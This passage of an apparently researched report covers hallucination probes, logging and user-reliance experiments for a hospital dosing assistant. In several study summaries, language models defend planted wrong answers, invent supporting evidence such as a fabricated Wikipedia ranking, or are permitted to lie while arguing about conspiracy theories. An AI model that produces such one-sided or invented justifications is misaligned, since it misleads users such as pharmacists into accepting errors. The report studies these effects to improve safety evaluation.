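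Even an inline probe reacts too late to keep a dose from being written. The model computes the hidden state at "500" only after it has chosen "500" and started on the next token. vLLM then generates at least one more token before stopping. If the screen displays each token immediately, the doctor will already have read "500 mg". The hospital's software therefore has to hold back at least the sentence containing the dose, whichever kind of probe it uses.

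Undercurrent lets engineers set a time limit for the probe, for example 250 milliseconds, and choose what happens when it expires. If the probe for the dorvacillin answer hangs and the system *fails open*, the answer continues without the check. The pharmacist sees 500 mg with no highlight, as if the probe had given it a low score. If the system *fails closed*, the answer stops and the pharmacist has to look up the dose. This is safer for the patient if the hospital still has enough staff and reference books to manage without the assistant. If the probe fails for a whole night in this mode, staff will have to look up the answer to every dosing question.

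If the probe doesn't run, the hospital should probably fail closed on questions about doses, withholding the answer. For a question about where to store a drug, it could fail open, showing the answer with the label "not checked". Without that label, users couldn't tell whether a missing highlight meant that the probe found nothing or that it never ran.

Time limits work less well on a busy server. In vLLM, waiting for one patient's probe holds up every request in the batch, so one slow check might delay 30 people. Khatri recommends against time limits in that situation. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent also drops the limit, logs a warning and from then on waits as long as the probe takes. A probe that hangs could then freeze the service, so the warning should reach an engineer immediately.

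For short answers about doses, an asynchronous probe with a delayed display may work better. Undercurrent gives an asynchronous probe's final verdict only after the probe has processed everything in its queue. The hospital's software could wait for that verdict before displaying the answer, while other users' answers continue.

The engineers would have to ensure that the queue doesn't overflow. In one of Khatri's tests, a deliberately slow probe took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When the queue could discard tokens, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 tokens. Since a dose may occupy a single token, that probe could easily miss it. With a setting that makes the model wait, the probe processed every token, but the model's speed fell by 53%.

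### What the checks cost

Khatri measured how much ordinary probes slow down GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a laptop without using a graphics processor. Speed with probes stayed within 7% of the speed without them, and some runs with probes were faster, so the difference was mostly noise. When timed directly, eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the model's 47 milliseconds.

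These figures are a poor guide to performance on a hospital's server. A graphics processor generates tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total. At 10 milliseconds per token, 1.28 milliseconds would be 13%. Undercurrent also requires engineers to turn off *CUDA graphs*, a feature that speeds up vLLM by replaying recorded sequences of operations, and the laptop test doesn't include the resulting slowdown.

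In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 of their probes beside Gemma-2-9B on one A100 graphics processor, with CUDA graphs on, and kept 97% to 98% of the normal throughput. At eight requests per second, the 99th-percentile delay per token rose by 5.5%, compared with 23.7% for small neural networks and 95.5% for probes that use a full sparse autoencoder. Most of the 1,000 probes were synthetic, so the test measures overhead, not accuracy. A hospital would need only a few probes, and every type added little overhead when it read a single layer at the last token.

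GateWatch probes take little compute because each one is a short logical rule about a few features, such as "A or B, but not C". A reviewer can read the whole rule, which isn't possible with an ordinary probe. But the feature names are machine-generated and sometimes wrong, and Spanioli and David haven't tested whether people understand the rules better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. The rules also did worst on tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. On a truthfulness task, they were 14.1 percentage points less accurate than the full autoencoder probe. Judging whether a dose suits a patient with kidney failure also depends on how two facts relate, so this method doesn't look promising for the dose assistant yet.

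The other way to check every answer is to send it to a second language model, which costs far more. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests, and the probes cost over 10,000 times less. The selected probe had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. Their summary says such a combination costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

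The weights in that error rate wouldn't suit a hospital. Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all its traffic is harmless. The selected probe therefore had a weighted error rate of only 2.64%, even though it missed 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several messages. A hospital would give more weight to missed errors and would probably send on more than 8% of its claims.

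When a probe takes little compute, nearly all the remaining work comes from the cases it passes on. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 1,300 of 10,000 claims at the sensitive setting. Looking up only those would take about 13% of the work of looking up every claim, if each lookup takes the same amount of work.

Long documents need separate attention because a dosing question may come with many pages of guidelines. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe, which averages scores over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A probe that used the highest scores instead missed none, but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts. Better designs avoided both problems. These tests used users' requests, so a probe for hallucinations may behave differently, but the hospital should still include its longest prompts in any trial.

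Reusing hidden states also saves memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Mevovan and Del Corro (2026) added a 35-million-parameter probe to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of toxic messages from a source not used in training, the probe scored an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model. Toxic language is probably easier to recognise than a wrong dose, though.

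An observer model saves less because it has to compute new hidden states. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* estimates that probing a small Llama model was 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15 to 500 times cheaper. These figures are from 2025, and model prices change quickly.

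### What a hospital can buy

The easiest products to buy are the groundedness checks that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have offered through their cloud services. These checks need only text, so they work with closed models.

Probes are mostly available as custom engineering work. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* includes monitors that run while a model answers in its list of the company's services. The best-documented commercial use of probes is Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. Rakuten wanted to remove personal information, such as names and addresses, from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it used synthetic ones. It then tested several detectors on real messages in English and Japanese.

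Probes on sparse autoencoder features handled the change to real data better than the other probes, and Rakuten deployed them. When Goodfire asked the small Llama model directly to find personal information, its F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.96 using the probe. However, an even smaller text model that Goodfire had trained for the task matched the probe on one measure and beat it on another. The main argument for the probe was that engineers can add new probes to a model that is already running with little extra computation.

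Rakuten staff helped write this evaluation, which makes the deployment credible, but it is still the vendor's account of its own product. The evaluation also doesn't show that the method would work for hallucinations, because someone can usually recognise an address from the message alone, whereas a wrong dose looks like a correct one. In an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire staff discussed why classifiers based on these features sometimes do worse than ordinary probes, including at detecting hallucinations.

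Resect AI, a Washington state start-up that launched in September 2026 with $25 million in funding, makes a more ambitious claim. According to GeekWire, the company says its patented technology monitors a model's internals, intervenes before a hallucination can occur, and creates an audit trail for compliance. A hospital would want these features, but Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding* describes the open-source technology and enterprise products as forthcoming. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) found that the company's public code repository was still empty.

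Resect has released two small models that check claims against documents by reading the text, not another model's hidden states. The larger one has 8 billion parameters and a balanced accuracy of 75.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims, according to Featherless' *Veritas-8B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a checker classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored only 2.3% higher than the open Qwen model it is based on. These scores don't show whether the product that is supposed to intervene inside a model works.

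There seems to be no public account of a hospital, bank or law firm running a hallucination probe in a live service. Google's and Rakuten's deployments show that the engineering is possible, but a hospital would have to test for itself whether such a probe is useful for checking doses.

### Records that let someone reconstruct a flag

Suppose the patient has a seizure and an investigator asks four months later what happened. The assistant's current answer to the same question won't help much, because the model, the guideline or the probe may have changed. The hospital should have stored the following when it gave the original answer (the details are invented):

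| Stored item | Dorvacillin case | What the investigator can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt | The doctor's question, the patient's kidney function and the hospital's standing instructions | Whether the model received the relevant facts |
| Fetched passages and their editions | Section 4, 2021 edition | Whether the guideline contained the dose |
| Answer, token by token | "500 mg every 12 hours", with a citation | Exactly what the model wrote |
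| Versions and settings | Model, serving software, numerical precision and sampling settings | Whether engineers can repeat the run |
| Probe and threshold | Version 3, layer 76, threshold 0.5 | Which rule decided whether to flag the dose |
| All scores, including low ones | 0.31 for "500" | Whether the probe nearly flagged it |
| Failures | No timeouts and no discarded tokens | Whether the probe checked the whole answer |
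| Display | The dose and citation, with no highlight | What the pharmacist saw |
| Decision | Approved at 03:12 without opening the guideline | What the pharmacist did with the answer |

A log of only flagged answers would omit this dose, which is the one the investigator needs. The hospital should therefore keep records of unflagged answers too. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but complaints about medical harm can arrive years later.

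Undercurrent's logs are not enough for this purpose because they record only the size and number format of the hidden states, and the version that sends logs to another server removes the prompt by default. Those are sensible privacy settings for a monitoring tool. The hospital could keep the full text in the protected system that holds its patient records and link it to the probe's scores by request number.

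It usually isn't worth storing the hidden states. In Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's hidden state has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB per token at 16 bits. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 8 MB, compared with a few kilobytes for its text, and 10,000 such answers take about 82 GB. If the hospital keeps the model's parameters, engineers can rerun the model on the stored prompt and answer to recompute the hidden states when they need them. The recomputed score may differ slightly, because a server can add numbers in a different order when the batch changes. The logged score should therefore be the official one, especially when it was close to the threshold.

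With a closed model, the hospital can't recompute anything once the vendor withdraws the version that produced the answer. The changed-number test also becomes impossible, so engineers should run it within days of a serious incident. They should also log the exact version, since vendors often reuse a model's general name for a newer one.

A model update also makes old and new scores hard to compare, because a score of 0.31 may correspond to a different risk with the new model and probe than with the old ones. If the number of flags per thousand answers halves after an update, the new model may be making fewer errors, or the probe may have stopped detecting them. The hospital should therefore keep its detector test results from before and after the update with the log.

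The serving software can force such changes too. Undercurrent supports only version 0.28 of vLLM, while Spanioli and David already used version 0.30 for GateWatch. A hospital that installs a security update to vLLM might have to turn off its probe until someone adapts the library. The log should show which answers went unchecked in the meantime.

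## What explanations do to users' judgment

The hospital's log might record that a pharmacist approved 500 mg at 03:12 after seeing a citation and no highlight, but it can't show what the same pharmacist would have done with a different display. Researchers run controlled experiments to learn how displays affect decisions. They make some of an assistant's answers wrong, randomly vary the explanations shown with the answers, and record which answers people accept. Most participants so far have been members of the public judging trivia, exam problems or news articles.

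### Measuring reliance

The two basic measures are the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept, called the overreliance rate. A good explanation widens the gap between the two. An explanation that raises both equally makes people more likely to accept answers but no better at judging which ones are right.

Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 72 (90%) of the right ones and 12 (60%) of the wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also report *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which here is 12 out of 84, or 14%. If half the answers had been wrong and the user had accepted them at the same rates, false trust would have been 40%. False trust measured in an experiment with many planted errors is therefore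 a poor estimate of false trust in a service that is usually right.

None of these measures shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a user may accept a right answer that they already knew. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed asking people for their own answer first, then showing the advice and asking again. This gives two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice was correct

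relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was correct and the advice was wrong

If a pharmacist starts with the wrong dose in 40 cases where the assistant has the right one, and switches to the right dose in 30 of them, the first rate is 75%. If the pharmacist starts with the right dose in 20 cases where the assistant is wrong, and keeps it in 8 of them, the second rate is 40%.

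Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, which in the example gives 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. A value of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. Bo and colleagues also count it as correct self-reliance when someone keeps a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one.

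### Explanations, passages and links

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed the main danger of explanations in an experiment where 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. Those who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten Wikipedia paragraphs and to 74% with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs.

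The averages hid a large difference between cases where GPT-3.5 was right and cases where it was wrong. When its verdict was right, people who read its explanation judged the claim correctly 87% of the time, compared with 79% for those who read the paragraphs. When its verdict was wrong, explanation readers were correct only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the paragraphs and 49% for those who saw only the claim. Each claim was either true or false, so explanation readers sided with a wrong explanation about two times in three. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

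A larger experiment separated the effects of explanations from those of links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Every participant saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three links.

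| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The study used questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the agreement rates themselves. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

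Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any of the links. Those who did click still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when people had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from who clicks rather than from what they read.

Some of the links' benefit may also have come from the answers that lacked them. Each participant saw some answers with links and some without, and 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. In a hospital where every answer has a citation, users would not see this contrast, and the benefit could be smaller. Theta's links were also real and mostly accurate. A pharmacist who opened the 2021 guideline would find 500 mg there and might become more confident in the wrong dose.

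Kim and colleagues also noticed that 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to hold more than two thirds of South Americans, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% when they were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. If newer models contradict themselves less, users will have this sign of an error less often.

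### When the explanation defends a planted error

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to checking an assistant against a guideline. Their 162 participants judged facts that an AI system had apparently extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

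The published results give overall acceptance, A, and overall accuracy, C. Because 70% of the answers were right, these two numbers also determine how many right answers (*a*) and wrong answers (*b*) people accepted:

A = 0.7a + 0.3b
C = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6. The last two columns below come from this calculation and are approximate.

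| Support | Time per correct judgment | Accepted overall | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People who read the explanation were the fastest, but they accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The difference between groups was larger for lists and summaries than for short facts such as a location.

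The way Irons and colleagues produced the explanations probably made this result worse. They prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was a planted error, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent review. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model free to reject answers would probably have misled fewer people.

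Still, the set-up resembles a common feature of real products, in which software asks a model to explain an answer it has already given. The explanation usually supports that answer. If a hospital adds a "Why this dose?" button that works this way, the 60% figure is a more relevant warning for that button than for a tool that checks the answer.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, and at a realistic error rate it could even be higher with the explanation. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Readers of the explanation would accept 30 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones, making 48 mistakes, while readers of the whole article would accept 13 wrong answers and reject 87 right ones, making 100. The explanation would avoid 69 needless rejections but let through 17 more wrong answers.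 That is better overall only if accepting a wrong answer is less than about four times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is unlikely for drug doses.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation. They gave problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam to 125 people with a high-school education, few of whom could solve them alone. Each person judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

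One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
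| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports the first claim for one-sided arguments but not for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as large with traces as with two-sided arguments, and overall accuracy was about 60% with either.

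The introduction goes further and states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by the paper's own definition, false trust was highest with no explanation.

The statistical tests in the appendix also limit the conclusions. For acceptance of wrong answers, the only significant difference is between one-sided and two-sided arguments (p = 0.017). The 7-point difference between two-sided arguments and no explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Two-sided arguments significantly improved overall accuracy over no explanation in one analysis (p = 0.032), but in a simpler comparison the effect ranges from 2.6 points worse to 17 points better. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

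There is reasonable evidence that explanations arguing both sides are safer than those arguing one. Si and colleagues also found this, with a similar trade-off. Showing both sides instead of one raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's one-sided verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Neither result was significantly better than the accuracy people reached by reading the Wikipedia paragraphs.

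People mostly chose the side they found more convincing. Sometimes the model failed to argue the side it had been given, so it argued for the same conclusion both times, and people adopted that conclusion. At other times, it invented support for the false side. For example, it defended the false claim that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins by presenting the ranking as if it came from Wikipedia.

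An explanation that argues both for and against the 500 mg dose would help the pharmacist most if the argument against it mentioned the manufacturer's 2024 limit. A model that had seen only the 2021 guideline might write instead that some patients need lower doses. That is true of most drugs, so the pharmacist would learn nothing about this one.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. The reverse would have been more accurate, because DeepSeek R1 wrote the trace before answering, while a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answer was finished. Kim and colleagues had earlier seen a related confusion among 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its supporting details as a somewhat faithful account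 of how it had arrived at the answer. Users may therefore mistake a justification for a causal explanation even when the software never presents it as one.

### Warnings, hedges and highlighted words

A deployer could leave the explanation unchanged and add a sign that the answer may be wrong. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose about equal amounts of good and bad advice.

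The first intervention added a fixed reminder to verify the information. The second highlighted uncertain words, colouring a token pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61% and red if below about 37%. The third removed the final answer from the advice, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

On the logic questions, both highlighting and the implied answer made people significantly better at ignoring bad advice, but people seemed to follow good advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed on these questions. Nothing significantly improved that ratio for the beans. The evidence for a reminder is thin because it is one significant result among a dozen comparisons, based on two logic questions. Bo and colleagues also expect the reminder's effect to fade as users get used to it.

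People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on the model appropriately. In some conditions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. On the logic tasks, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice, but would have reached 62% if they had always given the correct answer when either they or the model had it.

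Highlighting may work better for some kinds of content than others. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people used a language model to compare cars and highlighting did reduce overreliance. A low probability for a car's cargo volume suggests that the number is doubtful, but in a logical argument it may only mean that the model could have chosen a different word. Doses are more like cargo volumes, so highlighting might help somewhat in the hospital.

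Another option is to change the wording of explanations. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. Users overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by starting with "I am not sure" when confidence was low, narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

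An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust and made their answers more accurate, as Irons and colleagues note. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. Both approaches depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so neither is likely to help with an outdated guideline.

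*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. One intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues covering three kinds of task, this helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. For the dose assistant, "often wrong about patients with kidney failure" should therefore be more useful than "AI can make mistakes", provided the hospital's own tests support the specific warning.

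### Showing people a detector's verdict

The highlights in Bo and colleagues' experiment came from raw token probabilities, not from a detector trained to find false claims. It is hard to find an experiment that shows people a trained detector's output, including its false alarms and missed errors, and measures which answers they accept.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowdworkers pairs of answers, one of which was better supported or more complete, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pairs with notes about the answers' quality. One note warned, as a groundedness checker might, that verifiable references did not support the answer. The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

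That is a large improvement, but the notes were always true because the researchers knew how they had produced each answer. A real detector has to infer whether the documents support an answer. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Many workers also preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and they tended to ignore sources on matters of opinion.

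A real detector could make some decisions worse, because people may assume that an unflagged answer has been checked. Suppose people accept 26% of wrong doses when there are no flags. The hospital then adds a detector that flags 70% of wrong doses, and people accept only 10% of those, or 7% of all wrong doses. If they accept more than about 63% of the wrong doses the detector misses, which is 19% of all wrong doses, they will accept more in total than before. These numbers are assumed, but 63% is plausible because readers of the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

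### Why arguments mislead more than evidence

Irons and colleagues explain their result with earlier research on automation. Tools that gather information usually help people, while tools that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice errors. Some of Si and colleagues' results fit this account. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who saw only the Wikipedia paragraphs were right 54% of the time, compared with 43% for people who also saw the explanation. With 16 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

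But the presence of a verdict can't be the whole explanation. Theta's bare answers were already verdicts, and adding links to them reduced overreliance.

Explanations may also make checking seem unnecessary. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Spending more time doesn't seem to be enough, though. In Si and colleagues' experiment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. People who had both paragraphs and an explanation spent the longest on each claim, but still sided with most of the wrong explanations.

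A third account, which Fok and Weld proposed in 2023, seems to fit best. They argued that explanations help people make better decisions mainly when they let people verify the answer. In a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when checking the suggested route was much easier than solving the maze. Anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall, but a reader has to look elsewhere to check a paragraph defending 500 mg. This would explain why links, source passages and visible contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, while fluent arguments did not.

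It may also explain why reasoning traces did better than Palod and colleagues' abstract suggests. People called 43.5% of the traces unhelpful, and in those cases they rejected most of the answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly only 56% of the time. A confused trace may help people spot a wrong answer, but like a contradiction, it can do so only as long as confusion is visible in the model's output.

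Research on persuasion gives another reason to distrust arguments as evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Models could substantially raise or lower belief, and those arguing for the truth were not consistently more persuasive. Judging a conspiracy theory is very different from checking a dose, but a pharmacist who has only the model's argument is in a similar position to these participants.

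These effects depend on what users already know. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80% of the time without an explanation. People who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time without an explanation and 57% to 59% of the time with a trace, a summary or a two-sided argument. This group did slightly better with the trace than with the two-sided argument.

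Users also notice some errors from the quality of the text. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 58% of the people who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them by their poor content. A layperson would get no such sign from a false dose in a well-written answer, but a pharmacist who knows the drug might still find the number odd.

### Running a test with planted errors

A hospital can test its own display before launch, using invented patients so that nobody receives a wrong dose. The test needs a set of questions, right and wrong answers to each, and at least two displays to compare, such as the answer alone and the answer with a quoted passage and its edition date.

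Irons and colleagues' method for planting errors is easy to copy. They asked a model for plausible but incorrect answers, and one of the researchers then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail, because people might otherwise spot the errors by their style. The hospital should also include real mistakes that the assistant made in earlier testing, because invented errors may be easier to notice. At least some should come from outdated documents.

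The explanations and flags have to come from the system that the hospital will use, including its failures. If the engineers correct a poor explanation or remove a false alarm, they will be testing a different system. The instructions should also describe the display accurately. Calling a one-sided justification an independent check would repeat the problem in Irons and colleagues' study.

The number of wrong answers matters more than the number of participants. The hospital needs about 390 judgments of wrong answers per display to have a good chance of detecting a drop in acceptance of those answers from 50% to 40%. It needs more if each person makes several judgments, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the hospital needs about 7,800 judgments per display in total, but if 30% are wrong, about 1,300 are enough.

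A high error rate makes people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the hospital could compare displays at a 30% error rate and then retest the chosen one at a lower rate. Few hospitals could find enough pharmacists to give each display its own group, so each pharmacist could use every display on different questions in random order, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. Seeing several displays may exaggerate the differences between them, so the second test should use only the chosen display.

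Asking pharmacists to work out a dose themselves first lets the hospital calculate Schemmer's two rates, but it also makes them think harder than they might on a night shift. Bo and colleagues chose this design partly to keep people engaged. The hospital could therefore ask only half of the participants for a first answer and see whether the other half accept more errors.

The hospital's main measure should be how often users accept wrong doses, reported alongside how often they accept right ones. Before the test, the hospital should write down this measure and the result it would consider good enough. If the test includes a detector, the hospital should report acceptance separately for flagged and unflagged errors. The software, rather than an observer, should record how long each decision takes and whether anyone opens the source, because people behave differently when someone is watching.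 Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources in 64% of cases when thinking aloud for a researcher, but in 26% in the online experiment.

Helpfulness ratings can't replace these measures. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful, but it also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

When the test ends, the hospital should tell participants which doses were false, so that no pharmacist leaves remembering a planted dose as the right one. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a model's false arguments.

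## What happens when doctors and lawyers use the explanations

Most of these experiments used laypeople, who had little knowledge to help them resist a wrong answer. Studies of doctors suggest that expertise offers only partial protection. For lawyers, most of the evidence comes from tests of their research tools and from court rulings about invented citations.

### How much experience protects

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from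 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect of training. Senior radiology residents had much lower odds of automation bias than junior ones (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference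 of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences have planned a follow-up with 50 participants. It will test whether doctors resist errors better when they see the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

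### CORA and its citations

Neither experiment tested citations, which are the explanation a hospital is most likely to offer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied them with CORA, a RAG system for dermatology. The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

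The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

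No comparison group reconsidered the question without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering alone. That effect was probably small, because all 110 corrections happened when CORA was right. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer, no physician ended with the right one.

Chanda and colleagues calculated Schemmer's two rates, first overall and then according to whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

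| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on the citations. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. The overall rates, which make the physicians look moderately good at both tasks, don't show this difference.

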